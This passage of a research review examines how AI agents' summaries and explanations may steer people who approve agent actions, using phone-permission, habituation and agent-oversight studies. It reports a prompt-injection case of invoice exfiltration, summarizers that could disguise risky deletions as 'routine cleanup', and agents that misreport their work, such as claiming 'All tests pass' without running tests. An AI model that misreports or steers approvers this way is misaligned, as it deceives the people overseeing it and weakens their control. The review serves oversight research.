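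Tan and colleagues also varied the content of the purpose strings, testing 14 of them in a fictitious app called Party Planner. Participants rated some strings better than others, but approval rates did not differ significantly. In *The Power of Words*, Elbitar, Hart and Bugiel (2025) ran a much more detailed test. They broke real explanations from Android apps into components and recombined them into 320 texts. Each of 960 participants then judged four texts, one each for the camera, location, microphone and storage.

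The most generic text had the form "Without storage permission, the app cannot work correctly." In the researchers' statistical model, a typical participant had about a 64% chance of approving a request with this text, or odds of 1.76 to 1. The table applies the model's odds ratios to those odds, changing one component of the text at a time.

| Change to the generic text | Odds ratio | Approval rate |
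|---|---|---|
| Names a specific purpose, such as scanning documents | 1.12 | 66% |
| States what permission makes possible, not what refusal prevents | 1.03 | 64% |
| Adds "We do not collect or transfer any personal data outside your phone" | 1.43 | 72% |
| Adds that the user can change the setting at any time | 1.28 | 69% |
| Adds a pointer to the privacy policy | 1.07 | 65% |
| Asks politely ("We would like access…") | 0.71 | 56% |

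Only the promise about data, the reminder about settings and the polite request had statistically significant effects on approval. Naming a specific purpose made participants feel slightly better informed but had no clear effect on their decisions, though Elbitar and colleagues caution that their study could have missed a small effect. The pointer to the privacy policy also made participants feel better informed, although it contained no information about the request. Describing the benefit of approval instead of the downside of refusal, a form of goal framing, made no difference to approvals.

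The promise about data was the most effective addition, and participants had no way to check it. In the cheap-talk model, a rational user would ignore a promise that any app could make. Elbitar and colleagues suggest that some users may wrongly believe that app stores weed out dishonest requests. In practice, such promises appeared in only 2% of the 720 sentences and 6% of the 428 screens that the researchers analysed. Developers had apparently not settled on the wording that wins the most approvals, and a summarizer trained to increase approvals might find it sooner.

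The experiments therefore give little support to the idea that reasons help people choose between good and bad requests. Wording did affect decisions, with a gap of about 16 points between the polite request and the generic text with a promise. Decisions changed when the text offered reassurance or made the request sound optional, while the stated purpose had little effect.

### The copying-machine experiment

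The idea that an empty reason can work as well as a real one comes largely from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a copying machine in a university library and asked to go first. The experimenter gave some people no reason, some the reason "because I have to make copies", and some the reason "because I'm in a rush". The researchers counted the favour as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

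| Size of favour | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 9 of 15 (60%) | 14 of 15 (93%) | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Large | 6 of 25 (24%) | 6 of 25 (24%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for small favours but did not help with large ones. Langer and colleagues concluded that people follow a familiar script, agreeing to a favour when given a reason, until the request takes enough effort to make them think.

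The evidence for this is weak. For small favours, only five more people agreed when given an empty reason than when given none. In *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman calculates that this 33-point gap has a standard error of 14 points. The claim that an empty reason works better for small favours than for large ones is even less certain, with an estimate of 33 points and a standard error of 19. Gelman also points out that popular accounts often leave out the large favours, and so present a result from one condition as a general rule about the word "because".

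Later tests gave mixed results. Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, used the same set-up with different reasons and did not reproduce the original pattern. People agreed less often when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", so they must have paid some attention to the content. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. Benassi and colleagues (1993), in *The Mindfulness of Ostensibly Thoughtless Action*, did reproduce the pattern but argued that agreement is a poor measure of mindlessness. For example, someone could notice that a reason is empty and still let a stranger copy five pages.

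If the original pattern is real, empty reasons should have the most influence on requests that seem minor. That would matter for agent approvals because the summary affects how minor a request seems. In the copying machine experiment, people heard how many pages the experimenter had and could compare that with their own number. An approver who reads only "Delete old files to free space on the shared drive" does not know how much is at stake.

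### Habituation and warnings that hold attention

Reasons can't influence people who don't read them, and many participants in Berke and Johnson's experiment may not have read theirs. In a survey with three requests that took a little over two minutes, only 32% could identify the reason they had just seen, or say correctly that there had been none. Berke and Johnson repeated their analysis with just these participants and again found no significant effect, but they could do so only for the ride-share app, which nearly everyone approved anyway.

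Earlier versions of Android listed an app's permissions when the user installed it. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues examined whether users noticed and understood these lists. Berke and Johnson cite their work as evidence that users paid little attention to the lists and understood them poorly. In *Studying the Effectiveness of Android Application Permissions Requests*, Benton, Camp and Garg found that the lists were ineffective even with an extra text warning. The number of times other people had downloaded an app strongly affected whether participants installed it.

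Repetition may make this inattention worse through habituation, the weakening of a response to something a person sees repeatedly. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, warn that if a phone asks for permission too often in harmless situations, users may start approving every request without considering the consequences. Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, used brain scans and found that activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a security warning and kept falling after that. Changing the warning's appearance each time slowed the decline.

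Langer and colleagues' second experiment suggests that a familiar format can also reduce scrutiny. They mailed a pointless questionnaire to 40 physicians and 40 people from the telephone directory. Among physicians, 55% returned it when the cover letter had the usual form of a business letter and 32% when it did not. Among people from the directory, 20% returned it with the usual form and 37% without it. The researchers suggest that the physicians responded differently because they had more experience with such letters, but with about 20 people in each group, the pattern could be due to chance.

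People heed many security warnings in ordinary use, despite habituation. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million security warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and about a quarter of Chrome's. For warnings about a website's security certificate, the rates were 33% in Firefox and 70% in Chrome. The browsers had different users as well as different warning designs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of design.

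Some designs make people look at the important part of a dialog. In *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo et al., 2013), participants repeatedly answered a dialog in which one field contained nothing useful. The field then changed to show critical information. Some versions temporarily blocked the risky option to direct attention to the field. Participants who saw these versions were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision as those who saw an ordinary dialog.

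In an approval prompt, the effect of such a design would depend on who wrote the highlighted text. Highlighting "12 files without a backup" on a trusted card should help the approver, but highlighting the summarizer's "routine cleanup" would probably increase the summarizer's influence.

### From permissions to agent actions

The phone experiments suggest that a reassurance may sway an approver even if she cannot check it, and that she may feel well informed by an explanation she cannot recall. She may also be wrong about who wrote the explanation. In the 2021 experiment by Elbitar and colleagues, 37% of participants thought the operating system had written an explanation that came from the app's developer. The researchers recommend introducing the text with the app's name. Approvers could make the same mistake if a trusted card showed the agent's explanation without a label.

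Phone permissions differ from agent actions in ways that limit the comparison. A phone has a fixed list of permissions, and the operating system names the one an app requests. If the developer writes a misleading explanation for a location request, the dialog still shows that the app is requesting location. This makes a permission prompt more like a trusted card with a comment attached than like a narrated card. Agent actions are open-ended, and when the approver sees only a summary, the summarizer also names the action. The small effects of changing the explanation in a phone prompt cannot show how much influence the summarizer gains by naming the action.

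Users can also revoke a permission later, and Elbitar and colleagues found that reminding them of this raised approvals, but users often cannot undo an agent's deletion or payment. An app typically asks for each permission only a few times, while an agent may ask for approval many times in one session, so users have more opportunity to habituate. People wrote the explanations in these experiments, and all users of an app normally see the same text. A language model can write a new explanation for every request, which might slow habituation but would also make misleading wording harder to spot.

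In Berke and Johnson's experiment, the type of app requesting location access affected participants' decisions far more than the reasons given. Overall, 57% allowed access for the wallpaper app and 98% for the ride-share app. Participants knew which type of app was asking, and the developer's explanation could not disguise it. A summarizer, however, can disguise what an unfamiliar command does, for example by describing a risky deletion as a routine cleanup.

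## Experiments with people approving agent actions

None of the main experiments with human approvers changed only the wording, so none measured a steering effect. Hossain and colleagues came closest, giving two groups the same facts about the same actions in different arrangements. Other researchers changed the evidence people saw, the warnings they received or the control they had, or counted how many people refused a bad request. These experiments do show what makes people look more closely and how often they already approve bad actions, which limits how many more approvals wording could add. Kodathala and colleagues, by contrast, tested their trusted card on language models.

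### Adding and arranging evidence

In Hossain and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the company's auditor only summary totals. A prompt injection leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look normal. An approver can recognize the problem only by finding out how the agent made the file.

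The researchers designed a display for such cases, the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It quotes the user's original restriction word for word. Below it, the approver sees the file's history beside a card with the exact transfer. Just above the decision buttons, the display states that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer them to the auditor. It does not call this a violation, so the approver still has to compare the transfer with the restriction. She can also open the recorded events behind the statement. The software generates the whole display from a log of tool calls and their effects, and never uses the agent's own account.

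Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged six harmful and six legitimate requests, which gave 960 decisions. Twenty people were assigned to each of four displays: the short description, the version with exact arguments, a version that added the user's restriction and a full log of events in time order, and the ledger, which contained the same facts as the log. The table adds *d′* and *c*, calculated from the approval rates.

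| Display | Unsafe approved | Legitimate approved | *d′* | *c* | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | −0.75 | 16 s |
| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.45 | −0.56 | 23 s |
| Restriction and log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | −0.35 | 39 s |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 | −0.19 | 33 s |

People who used the ledger were more cautious than those who saw the short description, and they were also better at telling harmful requests from legitimate ones. Unsafe approvals fell to 24.2%, and legitimate approvals fell to 85.8%. If greater caution alone had caused the same drop in unsafe approvals, legitimate approvals would have fallen to about 71%.

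About three-quarters of the fall in unsafe approvals came from adding facts, and the rest from arranging them differently. Only the log and the ledger contain the same facts. Participants approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the ledger. After statistical adjustment, the unsafe approval rate was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Because this interval includes zero, the experiment does not establish that the arrangement made any difference. A study would need roughly 450 unsafe requests per display to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one between 39 and 29, and more if each person's decisions tend to be similar.

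The ledger includes a connection that readers of the log had to work out for themselves, so comparing the two is closer to testing a summarizer that mentions every fact but scatters the important ones. Even a clear result would not have measured a framing effect like the one between "96% are backed up" and "4% have no backup". In workflows with 12 steps, where working out the connection takes the most effort, participants approved 20 of 60 unsafe requests with the log and 13 of 60 with the ledger. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, they approved 7 of 30 with each display, and the reason may be that one sentence is too short to explain a long chain.

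Half of the requests in this experiment were harmful, far more than most users would see. If only 10 requests in 1,000 were harmful and people approved at the same rates as the volunteers, approvers using the ledger would refuse about 3 more harmful requests and about 58 more legitimate ones than approvers using the short description. That trade is worthwhile only if a wrong approval is more than about 19 times as bad as a wrong refusal. Approvers using the ledger would also spend almost five more hours reading. People who rarely see a harmful request might approve more of everything, so the real figures could differ considerably.

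The volunteers saw only correct statements of consequences. In a separate test, the software meant to produce such statements detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported insufficient evidence for six. Hossain and colleagues say that the next study should show people wrong or incomplete statements and measure whether they notice. One reason to worry about the seven missed violations is that students in Skitka's flight simulator came to rely on an aid to tell them when to look at the gauges.

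The same software can block actions without asking anyone. With one of the two agents tested, automatic blocking reduced malicious runs that ended in an unauthorized action from 52 of 120 to 6. It also reduced legitimate tasks the agent completed from 104 of 120 to 100. The researchers suggest leaving clear cases to the software and sending people the uncertain ones, with an explicit statement of what evidence is missing.

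### Refusals of a clearly dangerous command

Hossain and colleagues' volunteers knew their job was to judge requests, whereas developers using a coding agent see permission prompts while trying to finish something else. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a much larger experiment in that setting, with 1,053 paid testers who believed they were taking part in a general coding study. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which had no real effect if approved.

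Testers refused only 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier, a model that reviews an agent's actions automatically, blocked 937 of the same 1,053, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed 6 that testers had refused. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone.

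Since 86.4% of testers approved the command anyway, reassuring words could have raised approvals by at most 13.6 percentage points, while a warning could have lowered them by up to 86.4. Reassurance could have added even less later in a session, because refusals fell from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The real effects could be much smaller than these limits. If testers approved because they had stopped reading, they would not have read a warning in the same format either.

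The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with the habituation found in studies of security warnings, but it might have another cause. People who approve quickly may get through more prompts, so the testers who reached 50 prompts could have been less careful from the start. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own files at risk, which may have made them less careful than usual. Anthropic published the result to support a change to its product, and it did not report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused in the experiment.

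Without the testers' approval rate for harmless commands, nobody can calculate their sensitivity directly. If they approved harmless commands as often as Claude Code's users approve prompts in general (97%), their sensitivity (*d′*) would be about 0.8 and their response bias (*c*) about −1.5. They would then have been worse at telling good requests from bad ones than the volunteers who saw a short description, and much more willing to approve. Reassurance could have raised those volunteers' rate of unsafe approvals by as much as 45 percentage points.

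### The same requests under different rules

Letting people set rules in advance can reduce the number of prompts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, and a second had a model review the actions for them. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

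People who wrote rules blocked a smaller share of the unrequested actions than people who decided on every action, although the actions and their descriptions were the same. The difference was 20.1 percentage points (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The rule writers' blocking rate was also 14.5 points lower than the automated reviewer's. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts. The 35 rule writers faced 245 unrequested actions, and 148 of these (about 60%) went ahead, 133 of them because a person approved them. In the group that decided on every action, roughly 40% went ahead.

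The people with rules had reason to be more suspicious of each prompt. Five of the requested actions fell outside the four categories and ran without a prompt, so 7 of the 13 actions these people were asked about were unrequested, compared with 7 of 18 for the group that was prompted for every action. Yan's experiment compared whole permission systems that differed in several ways, so it cannot show what caused the extra approvals. People may have felt that their rules already gave them some protection, or they may have considered whether they would generally allow such an action instead of whether they had requested it.

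Yan kept the wording the same and changed its setting, the reverse of a steering experiment. The resulting gap of about 20 points is as large as many framing effects in laboratory studies. A steering effect measured in one permission system may therefore not apply to another, even if the summaries are identical.

### Warnings and noticing

An approver can refuse a bad action for the right reason only if she notices that something is wrong. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used a research platform called HAT-Lab to test whether people notice. The 303 participants worked with agents that the researchers had secretly manipulated. Each participant completed three of nine scenarios, which covered everyday and professional tasks such as choosing a job candidate, preparing a medical report or planning a trip.

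Participants received one of three warnings: a single notice at the start, a reminder beside every response, or an alert that interrupted them when the agent's output was suspicious. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything unusual. In the single-notice group, 8.6% had, compared with 20.0% in the reminder group and 25.0% in the alert group. Only 24% of the single-notice group had noticed the warning itself.

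These figures measure whether people noticed manipulation, not whether they approved the agent's work. Li and colleagues counted "Unsure" as well as "Yes" as noticing, and someone who felt unsure might still have accepted the work. Every scenario involved manipulation, so the experiment couldn't measure false alarms. The stronger warnings could have made people more willing to say "Unsure" about anything, without making them better at detecting manipulation. The share who could describe what had gone wrong is better evidence of improved detection. It rose from 2.7% with the notice to 17.2% with the alert, but the alert appeared at the suspicious output, so it also directed attention to the right place.

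The paper gives the group sizes both as about 100 people each and as 183, 60 and 60. The overall noticing rate of 14.1% fits the second set of sizes. With 60 people in each of the two smaller groups, the difference between 20% and 25% could easily be due to chance.

The alert seemed to help most when participants could check the output easily. Noticing rose from 9.8% with the single notice to 50% with the alert for answers based on a web search, and from 6.3% to 40% for cover letters. For travel plans and email, noticing reached only 15% with the alert. If each scenario had about 20 people in the alert condition, 15% is 3 people and 50% is 10, so the percentages are imprecise. But the pattern agrees with Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiment, in which explanations reduced errors when checking them was quick.

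Participants who had rated themselves confident at spotting problems with AI noticed about as often (8.0%) as those who had not (8.9%). Technical professionals noticed slightly less often than others under every type of warning. Li and colleagues call this an "Expert's Paradox", but the gap under the single notice (6.8% for technical professionals and 9.6% for others) is too small to support a general rule about experts.

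Participants who missed the manipulation often trusted the agent more after seeing the reminders or alerts. One technical professional said the alert had "improved my overall sense of safety". A summarizer that regularly added mild cautions to its descriptions might gain trust in the same way, and approvers might then scrutinize its other statements less.

### More confidence without better detection

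In *Are You Sure?*, people noticed more when warnings were stronger. But a clearer account of an agent's work may make people more certain that it contains no errors without making them better at finding errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Participants used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and keeps a written log of its steps. In the second and third studies, they judged finished answers instead of pending actions.

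In the first study, a participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to an online food order and believed it, but the cart contained only two. In another task, the agent compared annual passes to an aquarium with daily tickets, and 10 of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong result. The most common cause, in six attempts, was that the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of the participants in those six attempts noticed.

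The researchers then tried three ways of summarizing the log. Participants identified 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each design was tested with different questions, which may explain some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A general account of sensible steps can hide a step that the agent carried out badly.

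For the final study, the researchers built an interface around the checklist and linked each requirement to the evidence. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the ordinary log and four with the new interface. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants judged 35 of 48 answers correctly (72.9%) with the log and 37 of 48 (77.1%) with the new interface. Their average confidence rose from 4.2 to 4.6 on a seven-point scale, and from 3.6 to 4.8 when they accepted a wrong answer.

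The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report work out to participants accepting 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. Both of the extra correct judgments with the new interface came from accepting right answers that people might otherwise have doubted. The new interface therefore did not help people catch more errors, although they caught them about 40 seconds faster. With so few participants, the study could have missed a real improvement. The rise in confidence about accepted errors is also uncertain, because its 95% interval only just excludes zero.

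The checklist's most visible feature was a green tick beside each requirement marked as met. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement also got a tick if the agent wrongly reported that it had met it. Participants were in effect reading a well-organized summary that repeated the agent's mistakes. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, where the evidence came from a trusted record, confidence matched accuracy better with the ledger than with any other display. The studies differ in too many ways to prove that the source of the facts explains the contrast, but it is doubtful that a tidy layout helps if its facts come from the agent.

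*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) also found that confidence was a poor guide. In the experiment, 36 people did programming tasks with a coding agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes contained a defect that passed the automated checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran general checks that could not have revealed the defect, and others found evidence of it but misread it. The experiment varied the agent's work, not the description of it, but the result resembles Skitka's in that people looked for a problem mainly when something on the screen signalled one.

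A longer explanation would not necessarily help. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners said they skip or give up on the reasoning agents display because there is too much of it. One felt that following it closely turned a user of AI into "more of a maintainer of AI". How closely practitioners supervised agents also depended on risk, complexity, trust and time pressure. A summary that makes an action sound safe or simple affects at least the perceived risk and complexity.

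### Plausible plans and step-by-step approval

Some agents ask for approval of a whole plan before they start. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people can tell a sound plan from a flawed one. In the study, 248 people used an agent based on GPT-3.5 for six simulated tasks, such as exchanging currency, setting an alarm and booking a flight. Three of the agent's plans were sound and three had flaws. About half of the participants could edit the plans. Separately, about half could approve or change each action as the agent carried out the plan.

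The 127 people who could not edit all saw the same plans. On average, 87% trusted the sound plans to produce a correct result and 87% trusted the flawed ones, so by this measure their sensitivity was zero. The flawed plans were for the tasks that people in a pilot study had considered riskier, including the two that involved money, so one might have expected more caution.

Some of that trust was more reasonable than it looks. In the credit card task, the agent reached the correct result 78% of the time if nobody intervened, despite the flaw in its plan. Trust was more clearly misplaced in the currency task. The user wanted two exchanges, but the plan put both into one step, and the agent could perform only one action per step. Without edits to the plan, the agent never completed the task correctly, yet 84% of these participants trusted the plan. Training had covered this kind of error, and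 people who could edit had a button for splitting a step, but only 10% to 13% of them got a correct result.

Editing the plans did not make people's trust more accurate, and it made the sound plans slightly worse on average. He and colleagues suggest that the flawed plans were convincing because they had a clear, logical structure and covered most of what the user had asked for. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and current agents would make fewer of these mistakes. But their plans would probably look at least as convincing, so the remaining errors could be just as hard to find.

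The travel task is closer to approving a pending action. The plan was sound, but the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the user's request. Among people who could not edit the plan, the result was correct in 6% of cases when the agent worked alone and in 23% when a person approved each action. Approval clearly helped, but more than three-quarters of the results were still wrong, even though participants could compare the itinerary with the task description. In the other five tasks, step-by-step approval did not reliably improve the result.

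These comparisons varied how much control people had but not the plan descriptions, so they don't measure how much descriptions can steer approvals. They show that people can approve a bad plan because its description is plausible, even when nobody is trying to persuade them. Praise from a summarizer would have added few approvals of the flawed plans, since most people already trusted them. An accurate summary of the currency plan, stating that the agent would make only one of the two exchanges, might have changed far more decisions.

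In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* found that confirming an agent's work at intermediate steps instead of only at the end reduced completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it. Intermediate checks save time when a mistake would otherwise spoil later steps, but people still have to recognize the mistake.

Watching an agent continuously has its own drawbacks. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people who could observe, approve or veto an agent's actions on websites with manipulative designs. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary, oversight helped people avoid the manipulation but also narrowed their attention and increased their mental effort.

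*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, again with 48 people. The agent took fewer problematic actions when supervision centred on a plan, but participants did not improve as much at stopping such actions once they were visible.

By the participants' accounts, whether they intervened depended not only on having a button to stop the agent but also on whether a risky moment seemed to need their judgment. The experiment did not vary how those moments were described, but a summarizer's wording could plausibly affect whether they seem to need judgment. For example, a summarizer could describe the same click as "Finish the booking" or "Pay $900, non-refundable", and the second is more likely to make an approver stop and think.

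## Records from deployed agents

Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts and reject 39% of the plans it presents, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate for permission prompts at 93%. These records cover people working on their own projects, with their own files at risk, but like the experiments with human approvers, they do not measure a steering effect.

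### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex, though it adds that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. The rate alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations. Suppose one request in 100 is harmful. Attentive approvers who allow 97.9% of legitimate requests and 8% of harmful ones would approve 97% overall. Inattentive approvers who allow 97.1% of legitimate requests and 87% of harmful ones would also approve 97%.

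Better evidence of inattention comes from Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, most of whom approved a dangerous command, and from what developers say about themselves. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share for each kind ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

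Developers who reviewed code closely were not clearly more careful when approving actions. Among those who closely reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. Developers aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do this than the rest (70% versus 43%). This second gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might increase both the problems they hear of and the actions they approve.

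The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits. Some of those who approve "without close review" may read the description and skip the command. If so, the summarizer's wording would affect them most.

The 97% leaves out commands that users have allowed in advance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command, and that another 43% allow programs such as Python that can run almost anything. At some point, 62% of users had switched to a mode that skips permission prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. The mode that skips prompts was on at the start of 25% of interactive sessions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users automatically approve everything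 in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rises as users gain experience.

A summarizer has no influence over a command that never triggers a prompt, but it may influence a person's decision to stop being asked. If a reassuring description leads someone to choose "don't ask again", that choice also applies to later commands that the description did not cover. An experiment that counted only approvals of the displayed command would not measure this effect.

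### Why people reject more plans than commands

Rejecting a plan is often a way of asking for changes. In Anthropic's documentation, the option to reject is "No, keep planning", and the user then tells Claude what to change. If users rejected 39% of plans but always kept asking for changes until they approved one, they would reject about 0.64 plans per approval and never abandon a task. A request to run one command gives users much less to revise than a plan does.

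Users also have a larger role in deciding what goes into a plan than in how the agent carries it out. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and estimated that people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Among Wu and colleagues' respondents, 65% stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task and 54% when it chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach, but only 34% when it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Many of the rejected plans may therefore have been safe.

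Several other differences could contribute to the gap:

- **Readability:** A plan is prose written for the user, and a shell command is not.
- **Frequency:** Anthropic says that developers face dozens or hundreds of permission decisions a day, so habituation probably affects prompts more than plans.
- **Stakes:** One plan covers many later actions, so it deserves a longer look. Someone who has approved it also has good reason to approve the commands that carry it out.
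- **Length:** A longer text contains more to object to, although it also contains more to skip.

If people approve commands because they cannot read them, a clear summary of each command should help them refuse the bad ones. If they approve because they see too many prompts, they would soon stop reading the summaries too. An experiment could test which explanation is right by showing one group the actions as a plan and another group the same actions as separate commands.

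### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode, in which a classifier handles approvals. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had already flagged for review. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 out of 10, the level of deleting rows from a live production database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

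These sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, so they are not a random sample. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the pipeline flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 2,625 of 100,000 auto-mode sessions, the published percentages would give 63 sessions with serious harm in each group. Auto mode would look safer only because the pipeline had raised more false alarms about it. If the pipeline flagged manual sessions more often, the true gap would be larger than the published one. Anthropic's post does not give the flagging rates.

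Users also chose which mode to work in. Anthropic advised them to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, so the manual sessions may have included more work that could cause serious harm. In manual mode, commands covered by a broad standing permission run without a prompt, whereas auto mode ignores such permissions. Some of the harm in the "manually approved" sessions may therefore have come from commands that the user was never asked to approve.

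The two kinds of reviewer also saw different information. Anthropic removes the agent's messages and descriptions before the classifier reads a session, so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision, but a person at a permission prompt sees the description. This difference could partly explain the 3.9-point gap, but the data cannot separate its effect from those of the other differences.

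### What agents' final reports leave out

People also supervise agents after the actions have run. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent or objected to its work on 50.2% of prompts. To do this well, they need to know what the agent did, and the easiest place to look is the agent's final message.

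Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared these final messages with the recorded tool calls in 5,851 sessions from an earlier release of the same collection. They split each report into separate claims and matched each claim to at most one recorded action. Their omission measure is the share of actions left unmatched:

$$\text{omission} = 1 - \frac{\text{actions that some claim refers to}}{\text{all recorded actions}}$$

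Average omission was 0.906, so reports referred to about one action in eleven. A high score is almost inevitable because the measure counts each claim as covering at most one action, even a claim such as "I updated all 12 configuration files". The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims, which can match at most 7% of those actions. The measure also gives a file search the same weight as a permanent deletion, although a good summary would leave out the search and mention the deletion.

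For a second measure, a language model read only the report and listed the types of action it implied, such as reading, editing or running a command. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich scored the list against the log with F1, a standard measure that penalizes both missing and invented items. The average was 0.20, which they describe as recovering about a fifth of the log. This score also depends on length, since a list of four correct actions from a log of 59 would score 0.13, close to the median of 0.14.

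The low scores thus mostly result from summarizing long sessions in a few sentences, and they are not evidence that agents hide important actions. An unusually thin report would also have been a weak warning sign, since omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether reports drift toward the plan the agent announced at the start. They took the share of the report's steps that appear in the same order in the plan and subtracted the share that appear in the same order in the log. If an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, then skips the tests but reports all three steps, the result is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. A positive number means the report matches the plan more closely than the log.

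The median was zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But the number rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55. Some of this increase follows from the definitions. When the log contains every planned step in order, any part of the report that matches the plan also matches the log, so the number cannot be positive. It has more room to rise as the agent drops more steps. Adjusting for the lengths of the plan, log and report barely changed the result, but it does not remove this effect. Repeating the calculation with reports swapped between sessions would show how much of the increase is not due to the definitions.

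When simple rules could not match a claim to an action, a language model judged whether the log supported the claim. This step failed validation. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 of these judgments by hand and found 36% of the claims supported, while the model had labeled 67% supported. The two sets of judgments agreed on 56% of claims, not far above chance (a kappa of 0.185, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers therefore draw no conclusion about how many claims in reports are false. They still use the model's matches to measure omission, arguing that errors in the agent's favor would make omission look lower than it is.

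Some of the unsupported claims were about things a user would want to know. One report stated "All tests pass" although the agent had searched the test files but never run them.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 sessions, some from the same collection, for episodes in which a developer objected to or corrected something an agent had done. They identified 16,118. Agents had misreported their own work in 22.6% of these episodes, or about 3,600, so at most 18% of sessions contained such an episode. The overall rate of problems fell over time, but misreporting made up a growing share. The method finds only misreports that a developer noticed and complained about, so it would miss the most convincing ones.

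All of this evidence concerns reports written after the work, not requests for approval. A permission prompt usually describes one action, so it cannot omit ten of eleven actions as a report can, but it can omit facts about that action, such as the missing backups in the deletion example. The evidence on unsupported claims applies more directly to permission prompts, since an agent could also write "All tests pass" when it asks for permission to release the code.

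### Pull-request descriptions and acceptance

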